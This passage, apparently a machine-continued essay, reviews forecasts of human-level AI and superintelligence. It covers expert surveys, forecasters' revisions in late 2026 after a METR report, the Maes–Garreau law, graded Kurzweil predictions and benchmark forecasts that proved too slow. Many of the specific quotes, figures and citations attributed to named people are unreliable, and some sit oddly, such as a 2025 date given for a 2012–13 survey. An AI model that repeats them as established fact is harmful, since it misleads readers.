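The largest known effect of wording comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents asked about tasks gave 2047, while those asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, gave 2116.

The second event can't come decades after the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart, which is longer than the time from 2023 to most of the dates in the table.

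AI Impacts asked about occupations in steps. Respondents first considered particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general. It is hard to say which group was thinking more clearly. Those asked about tasks may have forgotten the difficult cases, and those asked about occupations may have confused what machines can do with what society will let them do, despite the instructions.

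Both dates also became much earlier within a year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, which were 13 and 48 years later than the dates in the next survey. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in both surveys, so a change of wording can't explain the shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. A 2019 survey by another group can't be used to fill in the trend, because it changed the definition of human-level machine intelligence.

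Even when surveys keep their definitions fixed, papers that cite them can attach the wrong definition to a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* applies the 2047 date to a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much less demanding than the one behind the 2047 date. A reader who relied on the paper would think that AI researchers expected machines to take until 2047 to match a typical human in most professions.

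Surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, according to the same review. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. This makes it less likely that differences between groups skewed the results, but enthusiasts within each group may still have been more likely to answer than their colleagues.

### Surveys about an intelligence explosion

In 2022 AI Impacts also asked its respondents about an argument, much like Good's, that AI that does nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct.

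Respondents were judging an argument, so their answers contain no date. On other questions in the survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, machines would be vastly better than people at all professions, and an 80% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster.

Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their 170 respondents gave an even chance of human-level machines by around 2040 to 2050. They gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. These figures suggest that most respondents expected a gap of many years, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's model of automated AI research, much of the change could happen within one year.

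Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assisting them to developing AI on its own, but their predictions of what would happen next varied widely. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers can see unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work for firms whose plans depend on rapid progress, so their greater confidence could come from better information or from self-selection.

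### The revisions of autumn 2026

On 19 November 2026 the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'*, in which Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as the next year. According to the article's summary, this was because AI is speeding up research and might start a runaway loop. Several well-known forecasters had said much the same in the previous two weeks, most of them in response to METR's 5 November report on Anthropic.

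Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued at its current pace, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. He based this estimate on METR's report and on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his own median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

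Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her, Christiano and Kokotajlo, but adds that even in the AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks to be years away, not months.

These forecasts should not count as independent opinions. They depend heavily on one redacted report, and the forecasters know one another's work well. Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones. One exception is Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who had already said in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he cites AI's performance in mathematics but concedes that it still falls short in common sense.

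The same evidence made others more doubtful. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be slow to become superhuman in other fields, because companies would need to collect data in those fields. METR measured how quickly AI was improving at well-specified tasks, so its report provides no evidence about how long that would take.

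Tadepalli also doubts the high estimates of how much AI helps researchers. He calculates that if AI made each of Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI models. When OpenAI gave its own staff a similar choice, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

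Tadepalli's remaining explanation for Anthropic's faster progress is that the company gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. This explanation is connected to AI making researchers more productive, because a company then has good reason to buy them more chips. If he is right, though, sustaining the pace will cost more each year, and better software alone will not be enough.

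OpenAI's research, published later in November, strengthened the case for caution. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing for himself, notes that Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Progress may have sped up more at one company than at the other, or their measures may differ in ways outsiders can't check.

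### Seventy years of dates

Many of the dates predicted for human-level AI have already passed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but by 1985 they were not. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century either, although he had called it only "more probable than not", so a single miss doesn't show that his probability was unreasonable. Yudkowsky's early estimate of 2021 has also passed, as has von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

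Vinge, who died in 2024, correctly predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005. His prediction that it would arrive by the end of 2030 is still open. None of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November claimed that it had already arrived, but several expect it well before then.

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasts that put human-level AI about 20 years away, no matter when they are made, reflect the habits of forecasters more than evidence about AI.

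A less damning explanation for part of this cluster is that forecasters might be more likely to publish dates around 20 years away, even if their private opinions are more spread out. Someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to publish a date, and someone who expects it in five risks being proved wrong soon. A date about 20 years away is close enough to interest readers without exposing the forecaster to an early test.

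Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Many writers have repeated this conclusion, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that it came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The 15-to-25-year cluster does not depend on that comparison.

Some of the newest forecasts fall within the cluster. The AI Impacts date of 2047 was 24 years away when respondents gave it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are 21 and 24 years away. But the AI Impacts dates have not stayed a constant distance away. Researchers gave roughly 2061 in 2016, 45 years ahead, and 2060 in 2022, 38 years ahead, before moving the date 13 years earlier in 2023.

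### Whether people predict what they will live to see

Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates early enough that they might benefit themselves. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to upload their minds to computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each person's predicted date fell close to their seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Kelly argued that people who make favourable predictions about future technology mostly give dates just within their own lifetimes.

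Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law by comparing each predicted date for AI with the year the predictor could expect to die. If the law held, most differences would be near zero. Instead, many predictors expected AI long before their deaths, and others long after. Maes's list may have been too small to show a real pattern, or the pattern may apply to predictions about mind uploading rather than AI in general, because uploading offers the predictor a way to avoid death.

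The habit of saying "20 years" could also produce the coincidence that Maes noticed. A 50-year-old professor who puts every breakthrough 20 years ahead will name the year he turns 70, even if he never considers his own lifespan. The motive is plausible for Kurzweil, who has said he wants to live to see the Singularity. But he would be 97 in 2045, well beyond an ordinary life expectancy, and a motive for choosing a date doesn't show that the date is wrong.

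### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has published an unusual number of dated predictions, which others can grade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described the world of 2009 and of 2019 in some detail. In 2010 he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009, calling 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 86%.

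Armstrong organised an independent check of the predictions for 2009, dividing them into 172 statements and asking volunteers to grade them. Their verdicts split about evenly between true and false, with the rest undecided. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, graded by 34 volunteers. He told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic changed some habits, perhaps temporarily. The results were much worse, with more than half of the verdicts a firm "false".

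Kurzweil's prediction about supercomputers shows how the two gradings of his predictions for 2009 could differ so much. He had predicted a supercomputer able to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, but the fastest machine of late 2009 managed fewer than two quadrillion. When critics pointed this out, he replied that Google's computers together amounted to one that powerful. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way, though the reply is not absurd. Kurzweil also gave credit to predictions that came true a little late. Many of his other predictions were that people would commonly use a technology, and a grader who only requires the technology to exist will score these higher than one who looks at what most people do.

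The percentage correct also depends on how graders divide predictions into separate statements. If a sentence contains an easy claim and a hard one, one grader may split it and record a success and a failure, while another might record a single partial success. The percentage also gives every prediction equal weight, although predicting in 1999 that portable computers would be common by 2009 took less foresight than predicting that people would routinely see virtual images through their glasses by 2019.

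Most of Kurzweil's wrong predictions for 2019 were too early. They are therefore better evidence that some of his remaining predictions will come true late than that they will never come true. His predictions for 2019 were also less accurate than those for 2009, which fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that errors grow with the length of the forecast. His prediction of human-level AI in 2029, from the same book, is a 30-year forecast, and his 2045 date for the Singularity, published in 2005, is a 40-year forecast.

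### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI's performance on particular tests have recently been wrong in the opposite direction. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. Gizmodo notes that a Google system reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and has graded his own forecasts alongside other people's. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above average, and AI passed 53% a year before the deadline. Most forecasters expected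 METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

Revenue grew faster than expected as well. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

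Some of the boldest forecasts have near-term dates. Gizmodo reports that Elon Musk predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic has forecast AGI by early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that forecast in testable terms and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

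Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If capability grows at a steady exponential rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

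A reviewer in 2026 can find that an event forecast for 2054 has already happened, but can't yet find that it will happen later than 2054. Any review of unfinished long-range forecasts will therefore count events that came sooner than expected and miss those that will come later. This bias affects the mathematics problem and the Olympiad medal, but not forecasts of a score on a fixed date, which can be checked for errors in both directions once the date arrives. Many of those forecasts were also too low.

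### What the record implies for an unprecedented event

Correcting today's forecasts for past errors can move the predicted date in either direction, depending on which errors one uses. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to take 13 years to win an Olympiad gold medal, and it took three. If their AGI forecast of 2047 is too late by the same proportion, the remaining 21 years become about five, which gives 2031. In the late 1950s, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. If the 2047 forecast is too early by that proportion, the 21 years become 84, which gives 2110.

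Neither the medal nor the chess title is a good guide to AGI, let alone to a Singularity. Both have fixed rules and an agreed test of success, and computers won them without being able to do most of the other things people do. Todd's results also suggest that forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of economic effects depend little on each other. He and most of the panel greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026. Someone who knew every benchmark score in advance could easily have overestimated the effect on the economy.

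A good record on benchmarks shows that a forecaster can tell when a trend is likely to continue for another year or two. Predicting when an intelligence explosion will happen also requires judging whether the difficulty of research will keep growing faster than AI's ability to do it, and nobody has a record of predicting that. Kurzweil's failed prediction about glasses is a good reason to distrust the precision of his dates, but it is weak evidence about whether machines can design better machines.

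Even the forecasts for 2027 will provide a weaker test than their boldness suggests. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance, near the middle of the range that Lifland and his colleagues gave, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it arrives, the result favours the bolder forecaster by a factor of ten. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 95% chance and the bolder forecaster gave it 50%.
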